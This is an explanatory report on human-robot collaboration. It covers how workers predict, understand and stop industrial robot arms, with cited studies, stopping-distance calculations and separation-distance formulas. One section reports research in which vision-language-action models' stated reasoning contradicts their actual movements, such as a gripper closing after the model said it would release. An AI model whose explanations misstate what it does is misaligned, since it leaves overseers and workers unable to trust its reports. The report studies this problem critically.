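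The idea has an advantage, because a robot that ignores the worker's movements is easier to foresee than one that keeps reacting to them. But the pilot had no comparison group, and two entries in 24 trials is not a low rate for factory work. At that rate, a worker who reached into the shared space 300 times a shift would trigger 25 last-moment stops. When a participant misjudged the distance, the automatic stop prevented contact, so the pilot supports using better information alongside safety functions, not in place of them.

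### When the robot adapts to the worker

If a robot arm's next move depends on the worker's last one, the worker has to predict both what the arm will do and how the robot will interpret the worker's behavior. Designers still often expect a robot to be easier to work with if it responds to the person beside it. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), which deals with hallway encounters, starts from the hypothesis that a robot should adjust the intention it signals according to how the person reacts.

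Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, tested this in a computer game. Participants moved a figure on a screen with their hand and collected diamonds alongside a virtual robot, without colliding with it. Each played with three robots. A simple one always went for the nearest diamond. A reactive one guessed which diamond the person wanted and chose another. A proactive one also predicted how the person would respond to its own choice, and took the lead when the person seemed undecided. The results for 21 people were as follows:

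| Robot | Average hesitation | Diamonds collected by the team | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.95 s | 18.9 | 19% |
| Reactive | 1.2 s | 15.2 | 33% |
| Proactive | 0.87 s | 17.1 | 47% |

With the reactive robot, people hesitated longest and the team collected the fewest diamonds. The person and the robot were probably each waiting for the other to commit, like two people trying to pass in a doorway. The simple robot ignored people but committed at once, and they worked around it. Pandya and colleagues think participants could easily predict it.

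Adaptation did not always cause hesitation, though. People hesitated least with the proactive robot, but only by 0.08 seconds compared with the simple one, a difference that may be due to chance. Whether the robot settles on a goal early seems to matter more than whether it takes the person into account. Participants also preferred the proactive robot, even though they collected more with the simple one, so their preference was a poor guide to how well they worked with a robot.

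A screen game cannot reproduce the risk of being hit by a 4 kg housing, and most participants had a technical background. Later designs would nevertheless make robots' actions depend on things much harder for a worker to observe. In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026) propose a robot that estimates a worker's mood and motivation and considers them when choosing its actions. It would also choose among three safety zones: one for the person's normal working space, one for outstretched arms, and one that allows for a fall.

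The design has so far been tested only in simulation. On a real bench, the arm might come closer to the worker on some days than on others because a camera had read the worker's face differently. The larger zone could protect the worker better, but the worker would struggle to foresee which zone applied. Fixing the zone for a whole shift, or showing it on the bench, would remove some of that uncertainty.

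### What learned controllers change

The legibility formula works for an observer who knows the possible goals and expects the arm to approach one of them efficiently. A learned controller can break both assumptions. At the gearbox bench, it might push one housing aside to reach another, or turn back halfway to improve its grip. A worker who is considering only "left housing" and "right housing" has no explanation for such a move.

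Even when everyone knows where a robot is going, sudden replanning, jitter or a strange recovery from an error can make its motion unpredictable, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026). The worker may correctly guess that the arm is heading for the right-hand housing and still be hit when it takes a detour. The paper recommends that motion become more predictable as uncertainty rises, and that the robot yield or ask for clarification if its movement can't resolve the ambiguity. Training a controller to complete a task does not guarantee these behaviors, so its designers would have to build them in or train for them.

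*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the formula for legibility to diffusion models, a kind of neural network that can generate movements, to control how clearly a robot's path shows its goal. This brings learned motion closer to the curves that Dragan and Srinivasa calculated, but smoothness and repeatability are separate requirements.

A display can show only what the robot's controller has already planned. If the controller plans half a second ahead, an arrow for an arm moving at 1 metre per second can be at most 50 cm long, and the next plan may send the arm in a different direction. The experiments avoided this problem by having a person steer the robot. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, a researcher steered the robot dog along a fixed route, and in Schreiter and colleagues' experiment, a researcher steered the platform, so the signals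 always matched what the machine did next. How people respond to a display that is sometimes wrong is largely untested in this work.

### Habit

The drop in startled reactions after the first approach suggests that people get used to robots, but familiarity helps them predict some movements more than others. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) cites research in which familiarity with an arm made its movements easier to predict, though the effect depended on how natural the movements were. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise found that practice helped people predict simple, efficient motion much more than unnatural motion. A worker may therefore learn to predict the gearbox arm's smooth curves within a day but never its odder movements.

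Experience can also make workers too confident in their predictions. Suppose a worker has watched the arm take the same path 300 times in a row. If every trip has the same independent chance of a deviation, that chance could still be as high as one in a hundred, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would average three deviations in a 300-trip shift. The calculation holds only while conditions such as the software and lighting stay the same.

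Workers may lean closer and look up less often as the robot makes more trips without incident, but none of these experiments followed people through weeks of routine and then changed the robot's path.

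## Can workers understand why a robot acts as it does?

Once the arm's path changes, habit no longer helps a worker at the gearbox bench unless they also know what produced the old path. But "why did it do that?" can mean several things, and a worker, a maintenance technician and an accident investigator don't all need the same answer.

### What there is to understand

| What a person might understand | A question at the gearbox bench |
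|---|---|
| The robot's current state and mode | Has the arm finished, has it failed, or is it waiting for my hand to leave? |
| The reason for one action | Why did it take housing seven and not housing six? |
| The general rule | How does it choose housings, and when does it slow down? |
| The cause of a failure | Why did housing seven slip out of the gripper? |

The worker beside the arm needs to know its state all the time, because an arm that is standing still may only be waiting. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* distinguishes explanations of why a system acted from displays of its current status. Workers can learn in advance how a machine works, but they have to keep checking what it is doing. At the gearbox bench, a trainer can explain on the first day that the arm slows when the scanner detects someone, but only a live display can show whether the scanner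 is detecting the worker now.

Workers need the reason for an action mainly when the action surprises them. According to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of robot explanations, people then tend to ask why the robot did one thing instead of another. If a robot arm skips housing six and takes seven, "six has a scratched bearing seat" explains the choice, and the worker can check it by looking. A true statement such as "seven was within reach" doesn't explain the choice if six was within reach too.

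The review calls these questions local because they concern one decision, and contrasts them with global questions about how the robot decides in general. A technician needs answers to the global questions because a repair has to work for the next thousand housings. If the arm rejected housing six because of a reflection, it will probably reject good housings again. The technician also has to know the arm's state before reaching in, since most of the US deaths that Layne studied happened during maintenance.

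After an event, an investigator has to reconstruct the state, the reason and the cause, and witnesses can supply only part of this. *RFM-HRI* (2026) distinguishes a failure, which people can observe, from the error inside the machine that led to it. A colleague may have seen the arm hit the rack, but only the robot's data can show that its controller miscalculated the arm's position. People may also report a failure when the equipment worked correctly, for instance if the arm stopped because the scanner detected a loose sleeve.

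Even a worker who sees a robot drop a part up close may be unable to tell why. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated an arm that dropped objects because its grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or the surface was too slippery. A program trained on the arm's force measurements identified the cause 99% of the time. The best program trained on camera images was right 55% of the time, compared with about 35% for guessing. None of the three causes was visible in the simulated images, whereas a real worker might notice oil on a part. Pathak and Krishna also did not test human observers. Still, an investigator who has video but no force data could easily pick the wrong cause.

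### Measuring understanding

Researchers often measure understanding with human-factors engineer Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments* describes the model as widely accepted.

Suppose the gearbox arm has stopped above the tray. The worker perceives that it is still, understands that the scanner has detected their sleeve, and predicts that the arm will continue once they step back. A worker who perceives only that the arm is still might step back and set it moving towards a colleague's hand.

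Endsley's middle level is broader than comprehensibility because it also covers what a situation means for the person's own work. A worker may understand that a stopped arm will restart by itself without knowing why it chose that housing.

One common test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, interrupts a task to ask people factual questions about it. Another, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, asks people to rate their own awareness, so it can't detect when someone is confident but wrong. Qu and colleagues interrupted participants during their search task with the robot dog but did not ask why the robot was going where it went, so they measured perception and projection more than understanding.

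### Experiments with failing robots

Many experiments on explanation measure whether people trust or like the robot, which is a poor substitute for testing what they know. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, Roesler (2023) had 51 people solve a disc puzzle with an industrial arm. The arm indicated each move, and the participant carried it out while checking it against a printed solution. In the second of three planned rounds, the arm indicated a wrong move. For some participants this was an ordinary mistake, and for others it broke the puzzle's rule against putting a large disc on a smaller one. Participants then had to press a mock emergency button.

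Average trust fell from 85 to 64 on a 100-point scale after the failure, and neither type of failure reduced it significantly more than the other. Roesler had expected people to forgive the ordinary mistake more readily, but participants did not find it more understandable than the rule-breaking one. The experiment therefore can't show whether understandable failures reduce trust less, and it had fewer participants than planned.

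Half the participants read that the robot arm was a colleague named Paul, and the other half read that it was a tool called PR-5. On a four-point scale, participants rated Paul 3.02 for transparency and PR-5 2.59, although Roesler notes that the robot was equally transparent in both cases. If a name and a description can make people feel that they understand a machine, a factory can't rely on workers' own ratings to find out whether they actually understand it.

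More recent work has tested robots that talk about their failures. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, asked 54 people to assemble puzzles with a robot arm that sometimes froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Afterwards the robot carried on without comment, apologised because something "might have gone wrong", or named the fault. People rated trust and intelligence higher when the robot acknowledged a failure, whether or not it named the fault. The vague apology did not give the cause, so these ratings could rise even if people understood the robot no better.

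The robot that named its fault also corrected misplaced and dropped pieces itself, so the effect of the explanation is hard to separate from that of the repair. Ratings fell less when the same failure recurred than when the failures varied, perhaps because a repeated fault is easier to anticipate. A familiar fault can still be dangerous, though all the failures in the experiment were harmless.

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, came closer to measuring control by recording whether people fixed a failure and how long they took. Fifty-five people each filled a shelf with the help of a two-armed robot, which failed with nine of the 16 objects. In the shortest explanation, the robot said it could not carry the object and asked the person to carry it. Longer explanations added the reason, such as the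 object's weight, and the longest also included the last step that had succeeded.

Success depended on the type of failure as well as the amount of explanation. Even the shortest explanation included an instruction, so people could often help without knowing the cause. An instruction may be enough when an object is too heavy, but it would not be enough if the robot had misidentified the object, because the instruction would be based on the same mistake. The researchers also arranged the failures and wrote the explanations in advance, whereas a real robot has to find the cause before it can explain it.

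Later research has not shown that explanations reliably lead people to intervene correctly. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites one study in which robots' explanations could fail to improve understanding or decisions, and another in which several levels of explanation helped. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment on AI advice in which people dealt best with wrong predictions under the conditions they trusted least. An explanation that workers like could therefore make them worse at catching errors, which is part of the general problem of over-reliance.

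### Giving people less to decipher

Explanations also don't change the worker's job. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) considers people who supervise AI in railway, electricity and air traffic control. It argues that someone who mostly watches and approves will struggle to reconstruct the system's reasoning even with an explanation, yet remains responsible for the outcome.

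Their alternative is to divide the AI into "interpretable primitives", small programs that each do one job a person can follow. People then set the strategy and decide which programs to use. Each program should have a clear purpose, a process a person can check, and a manageable size. "Identify the trains affected by a disruption at this place and time" is a better job for such a program than "Select the best rerouting strategy", which hides several trade-offs.

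At the gearbox bench, "choose the best housing" could become two steps: set aside any housing with a scratched bearing seat, then take the nearest one left. The scratch detector could still be a neural network, because the worker could check its results against the rejected housings without anyone having to understand how it works. But a learned controller that chooses the housing and sets the path and speed all at once would be hard to divide into such steps. Dettling and colleagues offer a method for finding suitable units but have not yet built or tested a system with it.

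### When a learned controller supplies the reason

Yu and colleagues list "auditable decision logic" among the safety requirements for industrial robots, but a learned controller has no written rules for a technician to look up.

Some vision-language-action models now generate a few sentences of reasoning before each movement. The model may have arrived at the movement in some other way, even if this text looks like an explanation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a robot's actions from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually produced them. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the text. If they replace "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in a driving model's reasoning, the car should turn right.

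In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated arm. They compared each stated intention to grasp or release an object with what the gripper did next. The gripper moved as stated in 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15%, and hardly moved in 76%. Some of the cases without movement may be consistent with the stated intention, for example if the gripper was already closed, but the opposite movements are harder to reconcile with it. When the stated intention was to release an object, the gripper closed in 24% of cases and opened in 9%.

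Replacing the text made little difference to the arm's success either. Over 100 trials, the arm completed 86% of tasks with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Editing the text changed some gripper commands, but the changes had no clear relation to what the text meant. A worker who read the text to find out why the arm had let go of a housing could easily be misled.

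Karnik and colleagues got a better result with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. They used a second network to detect and steer faulty reasoning, and the collision rate in 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The car also slowed more when its reasoning text mentioned braking. Generated reasoning can therefore influence a machine's actions in the intended direction, at least in some models.

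Even that model's text is unreliable in rare situations. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards into 66 street scenes. In one scene with a fallen cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 produced text about yielding, but its planned path steered without slowing down. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning and planned movement both responded properly to the hazard, and matched each other, in only 4.6% of cases. A model they trained specifically for consistency reached 7.6%. The models had never been trained on artificial images, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary driving, but workers are most likely to want an explanation when something unusual happens.

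Checking whether a robot's explanation matches its action can expose some false explanations. Foutter and colleagues make five checks, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the movement fits the stated reason. On ordinary driving data from Germany, their training raised the share of consistent explanations from 28% to 61%. But an explanation could pass every check without describing how the model produced the movement.

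Asking a separate AI model to diagnose a failure has similar problems. Pathak and Krishna showed images of failures to six vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. None did better than always choosing the most common cause, and the models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list reduced how often the model chose it from at least 78% to at most 6%. Four of the models did do better on dropped objects than always choosing the most common cause once they received the force measurements as text.

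At the gearbox bench, the conventional safety control may provide the most trustworthy explanation of a stop. If a written rule stops the arm whenever the scanner detects someone, a display can show that rule and the scanner reading that triggered it. If the learned controller seems to have passed over a housing because it was scratched, a technician could test that explanation by putting a sound housing in the same position, under the same light, and seeing whether the arm takes it. Repeated tests like this would be better evidence than a fluent explanation that mentions scratches.

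False explanations can also make people trust a machine less even when it works well. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which a self-driving car drove equally well throughout, but the number of errors in its explanations varied. As the errors increased, people's confidence in its driving fell. Workers who notice a few mistakes on the gearbox arm's display might therefore start to distrust the arm's movements, even if those are sound.

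### Does control depend on understanding?

*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of systems that keep people involved in AI decisions, argues that oversight becomes superficial without adequate explanation, because people can't properly evaluate results they don't understand. This seems too strong for a robot arm, which can move a long way before a worker finishes reading an explanation. The gearbox arm can travel 50 cm in half a second, enough time for a person reading four words a second to read two. One explanation in Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment, "I didn't fully close my gripper, so I couldn't place the object", has twelve words and would take three seconds to read.

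Producing a better explanation can take even longer. Karnik and colleagues' correction method took 4.4 seconds for each step of the simulated arm, while the gearbox arm crosses the bench in under a second. A fence or a scanner works without any explanation.

People can also recognise a wrong action without knowing what caused it. Roesler's participants had the correct moves on paper, so they could press the button without knowing why the arm had made a mistake. A gearbox worker who sees the arm heading for a colleague's hand knows enough to stop it. When a worker has to intervene in an emergency, knowing the task and having a clear view probably matter more than knowing why the robot acted as it did.

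Understanding becomes useful when there is time to think, and a shift at the gearbox bench offers at least three such occasions.

Before work starts, the crew can learn what the arm usually does and how it tends to fail. For a learned controller, test results can partly replace the missing rule. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed real test results for household robots to 112 people online, 11 of whom they later excluded. People felt better able to assess the robot when they saw success rates or descriptions of typical failures, and success rates had the larger effect. People who feel informed may still predict wrongly. The two kinds of information also have different uses. Suppose the gearbox arm drops one housing in 200, usually an oily one. A worker who knows the rate can expect one or two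 drops in a shift of 300 trips, and one who also knows the typical failure can try wiping the housings first.

Workers are more likely to want an explanation after a surprising event. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 people judged written scenarios about robots. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that they wanted an explanation by 3.3. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of teams of people and AI, finds that explanations work better when triggered by a specific need, such as a high-risk action, than when given continuously.

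If a robot arm swings wide and narrowly misses a worker's shoulder, the fix depends on the cause. If a crate on the bench was in the way, the worker can move it. If the camera registered a shadow as a crate, the arm may swing wide again whenever the light changes, and a technician has to fix the problem. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that when a robot simply acts, a misinterpretation can continue until its consequences appear, so the near miss may be the crew's only warning. Even a correct explanation may not let the worker fix the problem, since *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) finds that few systems let people start a correction themselves.

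Before a restart, someone has to judge whether the cause of the stop is gone. If a housing slipped because the robot's grip was weak, a stronger grip helps, but it may not help if the housing is oily. Pathak and Krishna calculate when a robot should ask a person instead of acting on its own diagnosis. In their example, a correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time. With these numbers, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. If a wrong repair adds 100 units instead, because the next housing could land on someone's hand, the threshold rises to about 91%.

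People may stop looking for the cause of a failure once the robot works again. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched a robot pick up and place objects, then bet money either on its success or on a fair coin. A success right after a failure fully restored their confidence. At the gearbox bench, one good trip after a restart would be little evidence that the problem is fixed if the arm drops only oily housings and the next one happens to be dry.

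The person restarting a robot also has to understand more than the robot itself. Knowing exactly why the palletizer had stopped would not have helped the colleague who pressed reset at Ottogi SF.

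## Can a person stop a robot in time?

A worker may recognise at once that the gearbox arm is heading for a colleague's hand and still be too slow to stop it. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, usually with a red button, and the arm keeps moving while the worker reaches for the button. Whether the arm stops in time depends on its speed, its starting distance from the colleague's hand, how quickly the worker responds and how soon the machine brakes.

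Most experiments on this question date from the 1980s, when standards bodies were deciding how fast a robot arm may move beside a person. Although robots have changed a great deal since then, the experiments mainly measured people, and there is little reason to think people react faster now.

### Noticing, deciding and reaching

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the response into three parts:

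T = Tp + Td + Tm

Tp is the time a person needs to notice a movement and recognise it as possibly dangerous, Td is the time to decide what to do, and Tm is the time to move the hand to the button. The arm arrives after d ÷ v seconds, where d is its distance from the person and v is its speed. The person can fail by pressing too late, or by judging the movement harmless and not pressing at all. The model adds the probabilities of these two failures to get the overall risk.

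Noticing the movement usually takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. It takes longer if, for example, the arm is small, contrasts poorly with its background or moves while the person is busy. The model allows about 0.3 seconds for a movement that is only just visible. If the movement is any less visible, the person can't be expected to notice it. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), the full report behind the model, gives the example of an operator whose back is turned, as Robert Williams's was in 1979.

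For the hand movement, the model uses Fitts' law, a rule from experimental psychology by which the time to reach a target rises with its distance and falls with its size:

Tm = Im × log₂(D ÷ S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the width of the button, and Im is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. If Im is 0.1 seconds, a worker needs 0.3 seconds to reach a button 4 cm wide and 30 cm away, and 0.4 seconds if the same button is 62 cm away. Doubling the distance adds only about a tenth of a second. But the formula assumes that the worker knows where the button is and has a free hand, so it leaves out the time a gearbox worker needs to let go of a 4 kg housing.

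Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured only the hand movement. A teach pendant is a hand-held unit that a technician uses to program and steer a robot arm. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held a mock pendant and watched a robot repeat a task. When the robot moved erratically, they lifted their fingers from a touch pad, which started a clock, and hit the stop button. Collins tested ten positions and two widths, and each man made 60 stops.

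People reached the one-inch button faster than the half-inch button in every position. Average reach times ran from 0.110 seconds, for a large button on the front of the pendant, to 0.169 seconds, for a small one on its left side. The hand could go straight to a button on the front, but had to change direction to reach the sides or the top. In the extra 0.059 seconds, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 1.5 cm, and one moving at 1 metre per second travels 6 cm.

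The width of the button affected the time less than the formula predicts. Over a reach of a few centimetres, halving the width should add at least 0.05 seconds, but Collins found a difference of at most 0.017 seconds. The buttons were mushroom-shaped, and people may not need to aim very precisely at a raised button they can hit with several fingers.

### When to press

The decision is harder to model because the worker may not be sure whether the movement is dangerous. Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal (here, a dangerous movement) from similar-looking noise (safe movements). Pressing to stop a dangerous movement is a hit, failing to press is a miss, and pressing to stop a safe movement is a false alarm.

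The theory gives the best threshold for pressing:

β = (1 − p) ÷ p × g

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and g is the stakes in a safe movement divided by the stakes in a dangerous one. Pressing is worthwhile when what the person sees is at least β times as likely during a dangerous movement as during a safe one.

Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous, a wrong stop causes 1 unit of loss, and a missed danger causes 1,000. Then β is about 1, and the worker should press the stop button as soon as the arm's movement looks more like a dangerous one than a safe one. If restarting the line is slow and a wrong stop causes 10 units of loss, β rises to about 10.

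How often the worker gets it right also depends on how different the two kinds of movement look. The theory expresses this as d′, the gap between the average safe and the average dangerous movement, measured in standard deviations. The following figures apply the theory to these invented costs:

| How different the movements look | Cost of a wrong stop | Dangerous movements missed | Wrong stops in 300 safe movements |
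|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly (d′ = 2) | 1 | 16% | 48 |
| Fairly (d′ = 2) | 10 | 56% | 5 |
| Very (d′ = 4) | 1 | 2% | 7 |
| Very (d′ = 4) | 10 | 8% | 1 or 2 |

In the second row, the worker misses more than half of the dangerous movements even with the threshold that minimizes expected losses. People tend to choose less extreme thresholds than the theoretical optimum, so they would probably miss fewer. Helander and Karwan warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can still push the threshold too high. Managers can lower it by reducing the loss from each wrong stop. To make dangerous movements easier to tell from safe ones, they would have to improve the lighting or the workers' skill, or have the arm move more legibly.

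### How far the arm gets

Helander and colleagues tested part of the model on nine men aged 20 to 60. An arm moved to a target position and back 20 to 30 times. On three of those trips, chosen at random, it went past the target, and the men had to hit a palm button. When the arm moved at 15 cm per second, they took about 0.4 seconds and it overran by 6 cm. At 25 cm per second, they took 0.31 seconds and it overran by about 7.5 cm. At 45 cm per second, they took about 0.25 seconds and it overran by 10.9 cm.

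Tripling the speed therefore did not triple the distance, because the men noticed the faster movement sooner. This compensation must have a limit, since noticing, deciding and pressing always take some time. The conditions were also favourable. The men had practised, they knew where the arm should stop, and at least one trip in ten was dangerous, whereas a gearbox worker might go months before the first dangerous one.

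In 1988, *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* tested nine men aged 20 to 30, none of whom worked in robot programming or maintenance. Besides speed and contrast, it considered the cost of a wrong decision. It measured how far the arm overran before a man pressed the button and how often he failed to respond. Researchers need both measures because an average reaction time leaves out failures to respond. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggested that the real problem might be failing to notice, because a technician's own task demands so much attention, and gave this as a reason to develop automatic sensors.

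In *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989), five students and four industrial workers did a task while monitoring a robot that sometimes moved unexpectedly. The arm overran further when it moved faster, when the task was more complex, and when the movement began at the edge of the person's vision. It also overran further in very dim light (10 lux), but raising the light above 100 lux brought no further improvement. More lamps would therefore help little in a well-lit factory, where workers looking at the part in their hands would still see the arm only at the edge of their vision.

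People can also dodge. Hattori, Yamada and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics and Individual Differences of Human Actions for Avoiding Harm to Eyes*, had a robot suddenly move a sharp tool towards people's eyes. Their reaction time depended on how far away the tool started, but not on the work they were doing. This seems to contradict Beauchamp, though an object coming straight at the face is much harder to overlook than an arm that goes past its target. Participants also differed in how quickly they reacted and how fast they moved away.

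In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people worked with a robot arm in virtual reality. They reported more surprise and fear when the arm moved faster, but its speed had less effect on their behavior than on their reported feelings.

In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) asked 41 seated people to press a mouse button to stop an approaching humanoid when it came as close as they found comfortable. The robot started 3.5 metres away and walked at 0.4 metres per second. To keep 80% of people comfortable, it would have had to stop between 0.88 and 1.47 metres away, depending on how it held its arms. These distances show that people with nothing else to do and a finger already on the button stop a slow robot well before it reaches them. Because the distances measure discomfort, they don't show how fast anyone reacted.

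Even these attentive people did not fully allow for the robot's reach. When it held its arms straight out, its hands were 45 cm in front of its torso, but people stopped it only 31 to 36 cm farther away than when its arms hung down. So on average, its outstretched hands ended up 9 to 14 cm closer to them than its torso did when its arms were down.

A person whose only job is to press a stop button can also protect someone else. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which a dancer lay beside a moving robot arm while an operator kept a hand over a red button. The operator had been tracking the end of the arm for 17 seconds when it came close to the dancer's thigh, and pressed the button, which froze the arm there. An onlooker called it "very close". Few factories would pay someone to do only this, and attention fades over a shift.

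### Where 250 millimetres per second came from

The best-known speed limit in robot safety is 250 mm per second. It applies when a technician steers an arm from close by, usually to program it or look for a fault. The American standard of 1986 set this limit for every part of the robot, and ISO adopted the figure and still uses it as its "reduced speed".

Etherton (1987) explains in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* that people were supposed to be able to recognise a hazard and react to it at this speed. Helander and colleagues called the figure "clearly arbitrary". Other bodies had chosen lower speeds. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, used about 15 cm per second, and a Japanese safety association recommended 14.

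Only the Japanese figure seems to have come from an experiment. Eleven people pressed a button on a pendant to raise a robot arm, but it moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. On average they took 0.53 seconds to stop it. To cover slower reactions, the researchers added two standard deviations, which gave 1.42 seconds. At 14 cm per second, the arm covers just under 20 cm in that time. A technician programming the arm might have their face 20 to 30 cm from it, so nearly everyone who tried could stop it before it struck. By the same calculation, an arm moving at 25 cm per second would cover 35.5 cm and hit the technician.

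Beauchamp assumed the same 20 to 30 cm and recommended a maximum of 17 cm per second for robots without a dead-man switch, which a person has to keep holding for the arm to move. With such a switch, the technician can stop the arm by letting go or, on some designs, squeezing harder, instead of reaching for a button. The switch doesn't shorten the time the technician needs to notice a problem and decide to stop the arm.

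People may also stand closer to a slow arm. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by the Japanese researcher Nagamachi, in which students stood at what they thought was the closest safe distance from an approaching arm. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 46 cm per second, but 1.3 cm when it moved at 14 cm per second. At that slower speed, the arm would cover the 1.3 cm in less than a tenth of a second. The students may have trusted the researchers not to let the arm hit them in a laboratory, and Helander and Karwan caution that people might judge differently at work.

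At a welding plant, operators stood 25 to 50 cm from the nozzle at the end of the arm to reprogram the welding points. The two operators recalled no accidents, but there had been a close call during programming, when the power failed and the arm suddenly dropped. About 30 times a day, an operator also went up to the arm to clean the welding tip and could not reach the emergency stop from there.

### The timing at the gearbox bench

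The distance that an arm covers before it stands still has two parts. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) models them in the usual way: the arm keeps its speed during the reaction time and then slows evenly to a halt. Its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so

distance = v × reaction time + v × braking time ÷ 2

This estimate assumes that the gearbox worker needs 0.7 seconds to react and press, including the instant before the brakes take hold. That is longer than the practised men took in Helander and colleagues' pilot and longer than the average in the Japanese test, but only half the Japanese allowance for slow reactions. The estimate also assumes that the arm needs 0.2 seconds to halt from 0.25 metres per second and 0.3 seconds from its full speed of 1 metre per second. At the lower speed, the arm travels 17.5 cm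 before braking and 2.5 cm while braking, a total of 20 cm. At full speed, it travels 70 cm before braking and 15 cm while braking, a total of 85 cm.

The reaction time has far more influence on the result than the brakes:

| Time until braking begins | Travel from 0.25 m/s | Travel from 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (automatic sensor, assumed) | 0.05 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.4 s (practised and expecting it) | 0.13 m | 0.55 m |
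| 0.7 s (assumed for the worker) | 0.20 m | 0.85 m |
| 1.42 s (slow reaction, Japanese test) | 0.38 m | 1.57 m |

At full speed, the arm travels 85 cm before a worker's stop halts it, farther than its trip of about 81 cm to the rack. If the arm sets off in a dangerous direction, it will arrive before the worker can stop it. Even perfect brakes would shorten the stopping distance only to 70 cm.

Pressing the stop button late may still reduce the harm. If a hand is 75 cm from the arm when the dangerous movement starts, the arm brakes for 5 cm before hitting it, which slows the arm to about 0.82 metres per second and removes a third of its energy. If the hand is less than 70 cm away, the arm hits it at full speed, and the press can only limit what happens after the impact, such as how long the arm keeps pushing.

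### How much sooner a sensor reacts

A scanner or camera can trigger a protective stop as soon as a person is too close, without waiting for anyone to recognise a danger. The international specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, defines how close is too close, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has incorporated the specification into its requirements, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces the formula for what the specification calls the protective separation distance:

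Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

For the gearbox bench, assume the sensor and controller need 0.1 seconds to react, the braking times are the same as before, and a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. The last three terms use sample values from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026).

| Term | What it allows for | Arm at 0.25 m/s | Arm at 1 m/s |
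|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's approach until the arm stands still | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Sr | The arm's travel before it brakes | 0.025 m | 0.10 m |
| Ss | The arm's braking distance | 0.025 m | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Zr | Error in the arm's measured position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
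| Sp | Total | 0.65 m | 1.01 m |

Most of the distance allows for the person's movement, so slowing the arm to a quarter of its speed shortens the total by only about a third. A worker standing at the bench is usually within this distance, too close for the arm to move at full speed. The arm could run fast while the worker is away fetching parts, but would otherwise have to stand still or limit its force.

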